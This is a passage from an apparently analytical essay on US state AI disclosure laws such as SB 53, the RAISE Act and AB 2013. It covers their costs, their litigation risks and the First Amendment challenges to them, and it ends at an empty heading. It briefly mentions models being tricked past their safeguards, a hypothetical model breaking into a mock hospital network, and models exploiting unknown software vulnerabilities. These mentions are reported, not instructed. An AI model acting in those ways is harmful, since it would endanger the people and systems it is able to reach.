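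More recently, WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) covered the latest AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. No company received a grade above C+. The evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier commitments to safety measures. The institute had registered its support for SB 53, so it was not neutral.

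If the finding is right, it helps the supporters' case less than it first appears. It suggests that companies, including the one that gave the warning, do weaken their voluntary promises over time. But SB 53 had been in force for six months by then, and it allows companies to weaken their frameworks if they publish and justify the change. Neither index shows that competition was the cause.

### A level playing field, and what Anthropic gains from it

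Suppose two companies each find that their latest model gives some help to a person trying to make a dangerous pathogen, but only one publishes the result. Customers may well conclude that that company's model is more dangerous. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection raised a version of this problem, noting that the documents companies publish with their models vary so much in depth that some models can look safer than others when they are not.

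If competing companies must all summarise their results, none can gain an advantage by withholding them. Anthropic and Senator Scott Wiener's office both called this a level playing field. Bommasani and colleagues go further and predict a "race to the top" in safety practices, because everyone could see when a company fell behind. Their prediction depends on outsiders verifying what companies publish, but SB 53 requires only that companies publish, not that anyone verify it.

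The law also applies less evenly than the phrase "level playing field" implies. A company can comply with a much thinner summary than its rivals publish, and some models aren't covered at all. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, pointed out that the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had used too little computing power to count as frontier models. Yet the US government's testing centre had found them far easier to hijack, or to trick past their safeguards, than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

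Anthropic was the first large AI company to back SB 53, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, and it had something to gain. It said the bill would formalise practices it already followed, so its own costs would be low, while any rival that published less would have to catch up. OpenAI might be one such rival, since Anthropic met all but two of the transparency index indicators that OpenAI met, and others as well. Anthropic could also expect credit with officials and customers for supporting regulation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* reported in December 2025 that Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply. Anthropic has since given money to a group that backs candidates who favour more oversight.

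The endorsement contains a partial answer to the charge of self-interest. Anthropic wrote that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar practices, and that the bill rightly exempted start-ups and smaller companies from unnecessary burdens. It also asked for stricter rules, which Anthropic itself would have to obey. It said that developers should have to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and that regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology changes.

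A start-up with little revenue has few duties under SB 53, which is a fairly good answer to anyone who thinks the law protects established companies from new ones. It is a weaker answer to the suspicion that the law suits Anthropic better than its large competitors. That suspicion is probably right, but a company can benefit from a rule that is also good for the public. A more useful test of the law is whether the published information helps anyone outside the company.

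### Checking companies against their own promises

Disclosure helps hold companies to their promises, which was Bores's main reason for the RAISE Act. SB 53 binds each company to its own framework, so a company that breaks a promise can now face a penalty as well as embarrassment.

Supporters expect people outside government to do much of the checking. Bommasani and colleagues say that journalists, academics, civil society groups and citizens are often the first to notice when a technology causes harm, partly because governments have limited resources. They therefore think companies should often disclose information to the public, though they accept that some of it should go only to a government agency or a trusted auditor.

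When AI companies publish their safety frameworks, outsiders can assess them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives each item in a company's framework a percentage score. Anthropic's policy got 90% for its promises to share evaluation results with the public, the government, its own staff and its board. It got only 50% for third-party replication of its evaluations, because the company promised to publish key materials but did not require anyone to repeat the tests.

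This kind of review can show that a promise is vague or missing, but not whether the company kept it, because the evidence is inside the company. An employee might report a broken promise, or the attorney general might investigate, but a reader with only the published documents would struggle to tell a careful test from a careless one described well. Bommasani and colleagues wanted companies to disclose how much time and access they gave outside evaluators, whether they paid them, and whether they restricted what the evaluators could say. SB 53 requires companies to disclose only the extent of the evaluators' involvement.

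### The evidence dilemma

The last argument for mandatory disclosure is that it could give states evidence for future laws. In his veto message for SB 1047, Newsom said that regulation should rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". But much of the data for such an analysis belongs to the companies, so a state that waits for evidence before regulating could wait a very long time if it has no way to get that data.

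The Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote calls the underlying problem an evidence dilemma. Because AI changes so fast, governments that act too early may lock in policies that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence about the risks before legislators commit to detailed rules.

A disclosure law lets a legislature act before scientists agree on the best way to test for a danger such as biological weapons risk. If the legislature required one particular test today, the test might be obsolete within two years, and companies would still have to run it. If it waited for scientists to agree, a dangerous model might come out first. Under a disclosure law, companies publish summaries of the tests they currently use, officials compare them over several model releases, and the legislature can then require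 the tests that seem to work. If the danger turns out to be smaller than people feared, the state will have imposed some paperwork and can repeal the law.

Bommasani and colleagues describe other uses for the same information. Government departments can use it to understand the AI products they buy, and enforcement agencies with few staff can use it to focus on the companies whose conduct looks worst. Encode's comparison with social media adds a warning about the consequences of acting too late.

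The evidence dilemma is a good reason to prefer disclosure to doing nothing. It is a weaker reason to prefer disclosure to stronger rules, because that case depends on the evidence arriving in time, the companies' summaries being detailed enough to compare, and the state employing people who can understand them. Ziosi and her co-authors say that California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also write that some risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed are now documented, including models that found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities. If so, there may be less time to gather evidence before acting than lawmakers expected.

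The people who wrote the Carnegie report know the law unusually well, but several of them helped to design the approach they are assessing. The report's lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the California report, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who worked on both, has since joined Anthropic. Another contributor now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI. The Carnegie report discloses all of this.

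### The criticism that disclosure is too weak

Some supporters of mandatory disclosure think SB 53 requires too little. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation calls the law a good first step but says a company could comply while telling the public, in effect, "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". The Assembly committee's analysis supports that reading, since it describes the law as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks.

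A large company would be unlikely to admit so much in public. A more realistic danger is that it writes a framework with weak commitments, such as thresholds so high that no model is likely to reach them. The company could then report its results accurately and comply. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge a related worry that some scholars call "transparency washing", in which campaigners win disclosure but nothing else improves.

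Americans for Responsible Innovation also says the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi and her co-authors, by contrast, describe an approach that empowers public bodies to verify what companies claim. The text of SB 53 supports the critics, because it does not require any official or auditor to look for violations. The California report itself said that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that independent verification was necessary.

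Another complaint is that too much of the information is kept private. In its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, warns that both voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure over public disclosure. SB 53's confidential reports to the state are an example.

California could not stop a dangerous release even if it had perfect information. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a federal law to include emergency powers, minimum standards and an agency that can update the rules. It argued that the RAISE Act, as New York's legislature had passed it, was a better model than SB 53 because that version required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable risks.

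Supporters of SB 53 mostly reply that disclosure is a first stage. Ziosi and her co-authors write that the law "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and Anthropic called it a foundation to build on. A modest law also produces more evidence than an ambitious bill that fails, and Newsom had already vetoed a stronger bill. When Wiener announced the new version, he ended one message with the words "No liability", MultiState reported. Newsom said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

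Later events only partly support the reply. Illinois went further than California by requiring yearly audits. Singer and Phillips-Robins had expected SB 53 to help supporters of New York's RAISE Act by letting them argue that the state should at least match California. Instead, Hochul used California's text as the starting point for weakening the stronger New York bill.

The reply also depends on who would write the second stage. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that many state legislatures pass hundreds of bills a year and could probably update a disclosure law when they need to, whereas Congress can take years to change a law even when most people agree it should. If Congress copied SB 53 and barred the states from going further, the first stage could last a long time.

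## The argument that disclosure laws slow innovation

Opponents argue that the burdens of these laws would outweigh the benefits to the public. They say companies would move staff from safety work to paperwork and release models later, and that small firms and developers of open-weight models would suffer most. They also say that legislators are setting rules before scientists know how to test for the dangers of AI, and that other countries would overtake the United States.

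Before the current laws existed, Chamber of Progress (2024) told California legislators that SB 1047 would "limit competition and slow innovation". In 2025 the group told Hochul that the RAISE Act lacked "a concrete benefit to public welfare", according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Bores replied that companies trying to meet profit targets or raise new funding have a strong incentive to take shortcuts on safety, and that the law should counter that incentive.

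Most of the industry letters date from May and June 2025, when the RAISE Act was much stricter than it is now. In May it still required yearly independent audits, and the version that passed in June still barred some releases. Hochul's amendments later brought the act close to SB 53. Several objections that were fair in June 2025 therefore barely apply to the final law.

### Staff time and paperwork

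Few people know how to test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, and a company can't quickly hire more. The AI Alliance (2025) complained that the RAISE Act would take time away from such testing by making these specialists prepare documents for the state. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, which Andreessen Horowitz published, add that a duty to assess catastrophic harms could draw people away from work on routine safety faults that affect more users.

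SB 53 adds less work than this argument suggests, because it doesn't require any new tests and, according to Anthropic, mostly formalises what many developers already do. The American Innovators Network, which opposed the RAISE Act, similarly argued in *Protect New York's Tech Economy* that the act would duplicate internal safety protocols many developers already follow. But if companies already do most of the work, the law can't take many people away from other work.

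Some of the work SB 53 requires is new, including confidential summaries of internal risk, incident reports and a whistleblower channel. In September 2025, CCIA, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce wrote that quarterly summaries were unnecessary and that a $1 million fine for a paperwork error was excessive. They asked for 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, according to the California Legislature's analysis. They had a point about the summaries, although the law lets a developer propose another reasonable schedule. The complaint about the fine is weaker, since $1 million is the maximum and the amount depends on how serious the violation is.

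### What the $600 billion estimate measures

CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) gives the largest figure in this debate. Trevor Wagener, CCIA's chief economist, estimated that the federal government would gain about $600 billion through 2035 if state AI laws were overridden, with about $39 billion from cheaper contractors and $561 billion from taxes on a larger economy.

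Wagener reached the $561 billion in three steps:

1. He took a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI would raise US output by 1.5% by 2035, or about $660 billion in that year.
2. He assumed that the gain would build up gradually from 2026, which gives about $3.2 trillion in extra output over the decade.
3. He multiplied that by 17.3%, the share of national output that the federal government usually collects.

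The first step of Wagener's calculation treats Penn Wharton's forecast of AI's effect as a forecast of preemption's effect. He labels the larger economy "GDP With Federal Preemption" and credits preemption with the entire gain over an official baseline. This assumes that AI would add nothing to the baseline by 2035 if state laws survive, though he writes only that those laws would push "most" of the benefits beyond the ten-year window. If preemption accounted for a tenth of the gain, the same method would give about $56 billion. Wagener describes several ways in which conflicting laws might slow the spread of AI, but he doesn't measure any of them.

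The $39 billion figure also depends on the assumption that uniform rules would increase the use of AI at professional services firms by 20%. Wagener multiplied this by a 15% productivity gain for workers who use AI and applied the resulting 3% to $1.3 trillion of federal contracts.

Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), he had estimated the total at up to $269 billion. His estimate of the contracting savings then fell from $65 billion to $39 billion while the tax gain rose from $204 billion to $561 billion, mostly because he switched to a different growth forecast. Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the $600 billion figure is based on CCIA's own assumptions, not an independent estimate.

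Even a better estimate of this kind couldn't isolate the cost of a disclosure law, because it would cover every state law on AI. Wagener counted 131 such laws enacted in 2025, using data last updated on 10 July, before Newsom signed SB 53 or Hochul signed the RAISE Act. Most of the harm he describes comes from businesses having to use different AI tools in different states, but SB 53 places no duties on an accountant or a consultant who uses a chatbot.

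Other industry estimates have the same limitation. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cites a projection that Colorado will lose 40,000 jobs and $7 billion in output because of a state law, but that law concerns algorithmic discrimination. Perault and Ramaswamy cite a fiscal summary's estimate that another California bill, AB 1018, could cost local government agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That bill would require developers to evaluate whether their systems treat groups of people differently.

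### An illustration of the cost

Suppose a large developer needs 20 full-time staff to comply with SB 53, at a cost of $400,000 each per year in pay and overheads. Both figures are invented for illustration. The total of $8 million a year would be 1.6% of revenue for a company that has just passed the law's $500 million revenue threshold, and 0.02% for a company with $40 billion in revenue.

Twenty people may be too many for a company that already publishes detailed system cards and too few for one that has never written a safety framework. Even if the total is right, it doesn't account for the shortage of specialists, since a company with $40 billion can pay more evaluators but may not be able to find them. The illustration does show that, relative to revenue, the burden is about 80 times heavier for the smallest company with the full duties than for the $40 billion company. The opponents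 are right that fixed costs favour big companies, but whether small companies have to pay those costs is a separate question.

### Delayed releases

Developers improve their models by testing and refining them repeatedly. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, CCIA and six other signatories argued that rigid checks before release don't suit this process. They objected to yearly audits and to the possibility that developers would need approval before releasing or significantly updating a model.

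In a letter published as Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025), a group of New York venture capitalists predicted that audits would delay development because there were too few qualified auditors to serve companies without a wait. They also predicted that an unproven auditing industry would gain great power over products.

California legislators responded to this worry in July 2025, when they added yearly audits to SB 53 but delayed them until 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Legislature's analysis that month. They removed the audits before the bill passed. The auditor shortage could still matter in Illinois, but no release there has to wait for the yearly audit's result. A more basic difficulty, which CCIA's Matt Schruers raised in December 2026, is that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit measures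 and against what standards, Keith reports.

No state ended up requiring approval before release, but the transparency report could still delay a model. A company that updates its models often might have to write many reports, although it has much control over how many, because its own framework defines which modifications are substantial enough to need one.

### Small firms

Perault and Ramaswamy make the fullest case that disclosure laws hurt start-ups. A large company may have hundreds of lawyers, while a start-up often has no general counsel, head of policy or communications team. They cite a study of Europe's privacy law, which found that profits fell by 12% at small companies and by less than 5% at large ones. They also argue that a large company can pay for compliance out of its other businesses, while a small one may have to raise its prices.

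The European study is reasonable evidence about laws that, like that privacy law, apply to companies of nearly every size. It is much weaker evidence about SB 53, whose main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The bills did not always distinguish between companies by size, as the table shows.

| Bill or law | Who has the main duties |
|---|---|
| SB 53, early July 2025 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever their revenue |
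| SB 53, after committee amendments in July 2025 | The same developers, if their revenue is above $100 million |
| SB 53, as enacted | The same developers, if their revenue is above $500 million |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Developers that have spent more than $100 million on computing power for training |
| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | The same as SB 53 |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months |

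Start-ups had more reason to worry under the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act. The American Innovators Network said that the bill's $100 million threshold counted training spending over a company's whole life, so "every startup will eventually be covered". This was an exaggeration, since a start-up that spent $2 million a year on training would have taken 50 years to reach the threshold. But the group also warned that the bill covered distilled models, which developers train on the outputs of a larger model, starting at a cost of only $5 million. That could have brought in much smaller companies.

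As enacted, SB 53 does not cover most start-ups, including those that adapt someone else's frontier model with a modest amount of extra training. A start-up that trains its own frontier model has only the lighter duties while its revenue is low. After Hochul signed the RAISE Act, the American Innovators Network welcomed her amendments in its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* for recognising "the unique needs of Little Tech". Its remaining complaint was that laws differ between states.

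In May 2025 CCIA signed the joint letter that said the RAISE Act would create barriers for new developers, but in September it joined the letter that criticised SB 53 for leaving small developers out, on the grounds that a small company such as DeepSeek can build a risky model. The California report on frontier AI had made the same point about thresholds based on a developer's size. CCIA could consistently want light rules based on each model's risk, regardless of who built it, but no revenue threshold could meet both objections.

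Smaller firms could still come under the main duties later. California's yearly review of the law's definitions could recommend tests based on what a model can do instead of on computing power or revenue. A start-up would immediately count as large if a company with enough revenue bought it. The FRONTIER Act would set its revenue threshold at $50 million, a tenth of SB 53's. The $8 million in the illustration above would be 16% of revenue for a company at that threshold. But such a company would also have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, so it could probably afford a few people to write reports, since $8 million is about 2.4% of that spending's yearly average.

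### Open-weight models

A developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable equipment can run or alter the model. The developer can't see what most users do with it and can't take it back. Meta launched the AI Alliance with IBM, and Tech:NYC, a trade group representing Meta and Google, urged Hochul to veto the RAISE Act, according to National Law Review.

The AI Alliance called the RAISE Act a likely "de facto ban on the release of large open source models in New York". CCIA (2025) argued that a developer should not be liable for what others do to its model, just as an engine maker is not liable if a mechanic alters a car's engine and it explodes. CCIA also objected to a clause that stopped developers from passing liability to users, because open-source licences have long relied on doing so. A coalition letter from the International Center for Law & Economics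 (2024) described SB 1047 as a "gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI" near the frontier.

These are good arguments against making developers liable for other people's misuse, but they have little bearing on disclosure. A developer can test a model before publishing the weights and summarise the results without predicting every use. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The deadline for reporting an incident runs from the day the developer discovers it, so the deadline does not penalise a developer for failing to monitor copies on other people's computers.

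SB 53 is less clear about incidents that involve an altered copy of a model. A developer must report incidents that concern "its" frontier models, which may or may not include models that outsiders have retrained. The trade groups' September letter asked legislators to state that a developer's duties don't extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified. The request was sensible, and the public would have lost little information if legislators had granted it.

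CCIA (2026) still objected to third-party liability in January 2026, after Hochul had signed the RAISE Act. The objection was fair at the time because the legislature had not yet enacted the amendments.

A disclosure duty could discourage open releases in another way. Suppose a developer's tests show that users can easily remove a model's safeguards. A company that keeps its weights private can say it will watch for misuse and withdraw the model if necessary. An open-weight developer would have to publish the same result but could not offer that reassurance, so it might decide not to release the weights. Start-ups that no disclosure law covers could then lose free models they build on, as the AI Alliance warned. Whether this would be a loss to the public depends on how dangerous the model was.

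### Rules written before the science is settled

The trade groups warned in their joint letter that technical progress could overtake "compliance checklists and fixed documentation criteria". Perault and Ramaswamy cite a 1998 child safety law that names fax as a valid way for parents to consent. They also note that legislators had to amend the RAISE Act to deal with distillation only months after introducing it.

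SB 53 mostly avoids this problem by not prescribing any tests. But the AI Alliance had the opposite complaint about the RAISE Act, that its safety protocol lacked clear standards for what would be satisfactory. In *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, NetChoice's director of policy, Hedger (2025), called the bill "exacting, yet vague". It is hard for a legislature to make a rule more precise while leaving more room for new methods, so opponents who ask for clear standards are asking for the kind of detail that is likely to become outdated.

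The computing threshold is the part of the law most likely to become outdated. The AI Alliance argued that the number of training operations is a poor guide to risk because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less computing power. If so, the law will miss some dangerous models. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will also be able to afford 10^26 operations, so the law could cover more of them, including for models no longer near the frontier. California's yearly review should help, but only if the legislature acts on the advice.

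Perault and Ramaswamy also doubt that paperwork improves safety. They write that the RAISE Act did not contain "a single provision that strengthens protections" against harmful use, and that a malicious developer could comply by setting up the required procedures. They were wrong about the bill they were discussing, which required developers to put appropriate safeguards in place, as their own article says. Their criticism fits SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act better, because those laws let companies choose their own safeguards.

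### China and other competitors

Hedger wrote that the RAISE Act "risks ceding American leadership" to unnamed countries with more pragmatic rules, and that this would damage national security and the economy. CCIA listed helping the United States "beat China in the AI race" among the benefits of preemption.

The argument is most plausible if American and Chinese developers are so close that even a short delay could change who is ahead. Disclosure rules also apply unevenly, because large American developers must publish risk summaries, while DeepSeek's models fell below SB 53's threshold when it passed.

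How much this matters depends on how much disclosure slows a company down. The delay in the illustration is far too small to change which country leads, and a company can write most of its report while it is still testing the model. Opponents would need to show that the work delays releases by more than a few days, and Hedger's letter has no figures on this.

He did point to the European Union, saying its approach had harmed technology and growth. The RAISE Act's sponsors used Europe to argue the reverse. Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores*, noted that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had voluntarily signed the EU's code of practice, and argued that New York's requirements must therefore be feasible. This is a good answer to the claim that such duties are unworkable, but it doesn't show that they cause no delay, because a company may accept a slower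 release in order to sell in Europe.

### What companies have done since January 2026

The number of companies leaving California and the pace of model releases since SB 53 took effect are both hard to interpret as evidence of whether the law slows innovation.

Opponents of the RAISE Act predicted that developers would leave New York. But Perault and Ramaswamy argue that a developer can't escape laws like these by leaving a state, because the laws can still apply when people there use its model. If they are right, SB 53 gives a company little reason to move its offices, and taxes, rents and the supply of engineers would explain most moves. The law might still be expensive for a company that stayed.

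A company withdrawing a product from a state would be a better sign of trouble. At the December 2026 panel, Schruers said that inconsistent state requirements could lead some services to withdraw, but Keith's report of the discussion includes no example of a service that had done so. Schruers was talking about state technology rules in general, including age verification, so an example might not have involved a disclosure law.

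Counting model releases before and after January 2026 would not isolate SB 53's effect either. Release dates also depend on when chips arrive, how long training takes and what rivals are doing, so releases could speed up even if the law slowed them down. Several developers had also changed their practices before the law took effect, partly because of the European code. There is also no good comparison group, since the law gives its main duties to the biggest frontier developers, and the companies it leaves out differ from them in size and in the models they build.

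A slower release could also mean that the law was working. A developer might hold a model back because writing the public summary led its managers to look harder at a bad test result. Opponents and supporters of the law would disagree about whether to count that as a delay or a success. Companies that think the law is slowing them down are free to publish the most useful evidence, which would be their own records of how long they held finished models for a transparency report, and why.

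## The argument that disclosure invites litigation

Disclosure laws could lead to lawsuits both against AI companies and by them. Injured people and shareholders could use published test results as evidence, which might lead companies to test less or record less. A company might also sue to avoid revealing trade secrets. Some companies have argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, bars states from requiring certain disclosures.

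### Test results as evidence

CCIA fought the early New York bill partly because it did not want developers to be liable for what other people do with their models. SB 53 creates no such liability. But someone suing under older law, such as negligence, could still use what SB 53 requires a company to publish.

Suppose a developer reports that its model, working alone and with its safeguards on, broke into a mock hospital network in 8 of 100 attempts. The developer releases the model, and a criminal uses it to attack a real hospital. If the hospital sues for negligence, it generally has to prove that the developer owed it a duty of care, that the developer acted unreasonably, and that this unreasonable conduct caused the damage. The report helps mainly with the second point, because it shows that the developer knew of the danger, and the hospital's lawyers can ask why it released the model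 anyway. The report doesn't establish that the developer owed the hospital any duty, or that the attack would have failed without the model.

The report would be most useful to the hospital early in the case, when a court can dismiss the lawsuit if the complaint contains too few facts. A public report supplies some. In discovery, the later stage when each side must hand over relevant documents, the hospital could usually demand the internal test records even if the company had published nothing.

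Shareholders who sue for federal securities fraud generally have to show that the company made a materially misleading statement and either knew it was misleading or was reckless about it. This is harder to show if the company honestly reported a bad test result, and much easier if it published a reassuring report and a leaked test then contradicts it.

A company that feared these suits could run fewer tests, but a jury might think it careless not to look for an obvious danger, and the company would still have to run whatever tests its framework promises. It could more easily disclose less detail. SB 53 requires only a summary of the results, so a cautious lawyer could replace "8 of 100 attempts" with "limited success in some settings". The ban on misleading statements would stop the company from hiding a serious result behind a false assurance, but it would not necessarily rule out vague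 wording. The argument is therefore more convincing as a prediction that companies will write vaguer reports than as a prediction that they will test less.

The argument also applies to few lawsuits over harm to one person, because SB 53's risk assessments cover only catastrophes and would rarely help those plaintiffs. And a detailed report can help the defendant, since it may be the best evidence that the company looked for the problem and took reasonable steps to fix it.

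### What the statutes say about private suits

The usual reply to this argument is that only the state can enforce these laws. In California this is true of the penalties, which a court can impose in an action "brought only by the Attorney General", according to the text in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026). When the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, it could not seek a penalty itself. Whistleblowers can sue, but Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) says they can win only attorneys' fees and injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop something.

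New York's act bars private suits over violations, as the insurance publisher IRMI notes. But neither that bar nor California's penalty clause stops an injured person from quoting a published report in a negligence case.

Illinois may give plaintiffs better evidence than either of the other two states, however they sue. A public summary of an independent audit could show that a company had ignored its own safety plan, and a jury might trust an auditor more than it trusts the company's critics.

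Making the reports inadmissible in damages suits would address the risk of litigation more precisely than dropping the disclosure duty. Congress adopted this rule for the National Transportation Safety Board's reports on air accidents. A similar rule for AI safety reports would give companies less reason to write vaguely, but people with a good claim would lose useful evidence.

### Trade secrets and security weaknesses

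xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has pressed the trade-secret objection in court. Its suit concerns another California law, Assembly Bill (AB) 2013, which requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train their models. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains that xAI called the forced disclosure of its trade secrets a violation of the Fifth Amendment, which restricts the government's power to take private property.

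If a company has found an unusually good source of data or a better way to clean it, a rival could plausibly save months of work by reading about it. But PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that xAI did not describe its secrets precisely enough to separate them from general knowledge in the field. The judge, Jesus Bernal, accepted that a dataset could in theory be a trade secret, so a company with a more specific complaint might do better.

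CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, objects on its page *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that xAI is claiming ownership of information it got from other people. The page also says that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply. That suggests they could tolerate the summaries, though companies often obey laws that burden them.

SB 53 threatens trade secrets less than AB 2013 does. It covers safety tests and risk management, not the sources of training data, and it lets companies redact trade secrets. AB 2013's twelve required topics include the sources or owners of the datasets and any cleaning or modification of the data, details a rival might want.

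A safety report could still help attackers if it explained exactly how testers got past a model's safeguards. Companies can avoid this by redacting the details, or by saying that disguised requests sometimes worked but not printing them. The California Legislature's *Cal SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers* keeps incident reports, internal-use summaries and reports from covered employees confidential.

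Those documents create one new risk, since a hacker who broke into the state's files could read about weaknesses at several companies at once. Otherwise the redaction rules answer the objection well, although a company could misuse them to remove an embarrassing result.

### The standards for compelled speech

A state that orders a company to publish something is regulating speech, even if every word is true. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards that courts may apply:

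- Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertising, a state can require purely factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures if they are reasonably related to a substantial government interest and not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws that get this treatment survive.
- Under *Central Hudson*, an intermediate standard for commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and must not be more extensive than necessary.
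- Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Laws rarely survive.

The choice of standard often decides the case. The court first decides whether the speech is commercial, which traditionally means that it proposes a sale, although courts have extended the category to speech such as product warnings. If the speech is commercial, the court then chooses between the two easier standards. Judges disagree about how far *Zauderer* reaches, and a minority would limit it to disclosures that correct misleading advertising.

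The requirement that disclosures be "uncontroversial" has also become harder to meet. Sokhansanj and Arnold trace this to a 2018 Supreme Court decision about notices in crisis pregnancy centres. Courts have since blocked cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and glyphosate, a weedkiller, because scientists disagreed about the danger. Scientists also disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

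### X Corp. v. Bonta

California's AB 587, enacted in 2022, required large social media companies to post their terms of service and report to the attorney general twice a year. In each report, they had to state whether their terms defined categories such as hate speech, extremism, disinformation and foreign political interference, and give any definitions. They also had to report how many posts they had flagged and removed in each category. A violation could cost a company up to $15,000 a day.

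X Corp., which owns the social media platform X, sued in September 2023. A district judge applied *Zauderer* and refused to block the law, reasoning that companies only had to describe policies they already had. A year after X sued, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, reversed that decision as it applied to the category reports.

Judge Smith (2024), in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, wrote that the category reports were not commercial speech because they were not advertisements, X had no economic motive to produce them, and they would reveal its opinions on bitterly contested subjects. California argued that the law was only a transparency measure. Smith wrote that the relevant question was "Transparency into what?" He gave the example of a law requiring a company to disclose its managers' political affiliations. Customers might well want to know them, but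 their interest would not make the disclosure commercial speech.

Smith therefore applied strict scrutiny, and California did not claim that the reporting requirement could survive it. He suggested that a state could inform consumers less intrusively, for example by requiring a company to say whether it moderated a category of content without having to define that category. He did not say that such a law would be constitutional.

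The ruling did not bar all transparency laws. Smith left open whether California could require companies to disclose the text of their terms and describe how they enforce them, without naming controversial categories. He was also ruling on a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law while a case continues, so he had to decide only whether X was likely to win.

A month earlier, the Ninth Circuit had blocked another California reporting duty in a suit by NetChoice. That law required online companies to assess and reduce the risk that their products would expose children to harmful material. AEI, a Washington think tank, quotes the court's objection that the law "deputizes covered businesses into serving as censors for the State". SB 53 also requires companies to write about risks, but mostly ones such as weapons, crimes and loss of control, not children's exposure to lawful speech.

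### xAI's suit over AB 2013

xAI sued California in December 2025, days before AB 2013 took effect. According to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*, the company brought claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments in the federal court for the Central District of California. Besides its trade-secret claim, it argued that the law was too vague and that California wanted to influence its models' outputs by exposing the data behind them.

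On 4 March 2026, Bernal refused to block the law. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, reproduces much of his reasoning. He found that the summaries were likely commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. For example, a customer might want to know whether a model had trained on medical data before relying on it for medical questions. He saw nothing in the law's wording to suggest that California was trying to control what the models say.

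Bernal was inclined to think the disclosures factual and uncontroversial, but he then applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. That choice made California's win less secure. He wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" once both sides had produced more evidence, for instance about how useful the summaries are to consumers. On vagueness, he found that the list of required topics made "high-level summary" clear enough for now.

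xAI appealed, and Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports that it called the decision "flawed from top to bottom". Among the groups that took California's side is one that exists to defend free speech. In Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, it argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products.

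The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. The judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case and cited recent decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026) in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. Judges' questions do not always predict their votes. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that the court had not published a decision by 28 November. AB 2013 remained in force during the appeal.

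### The climate ruling of November 2026

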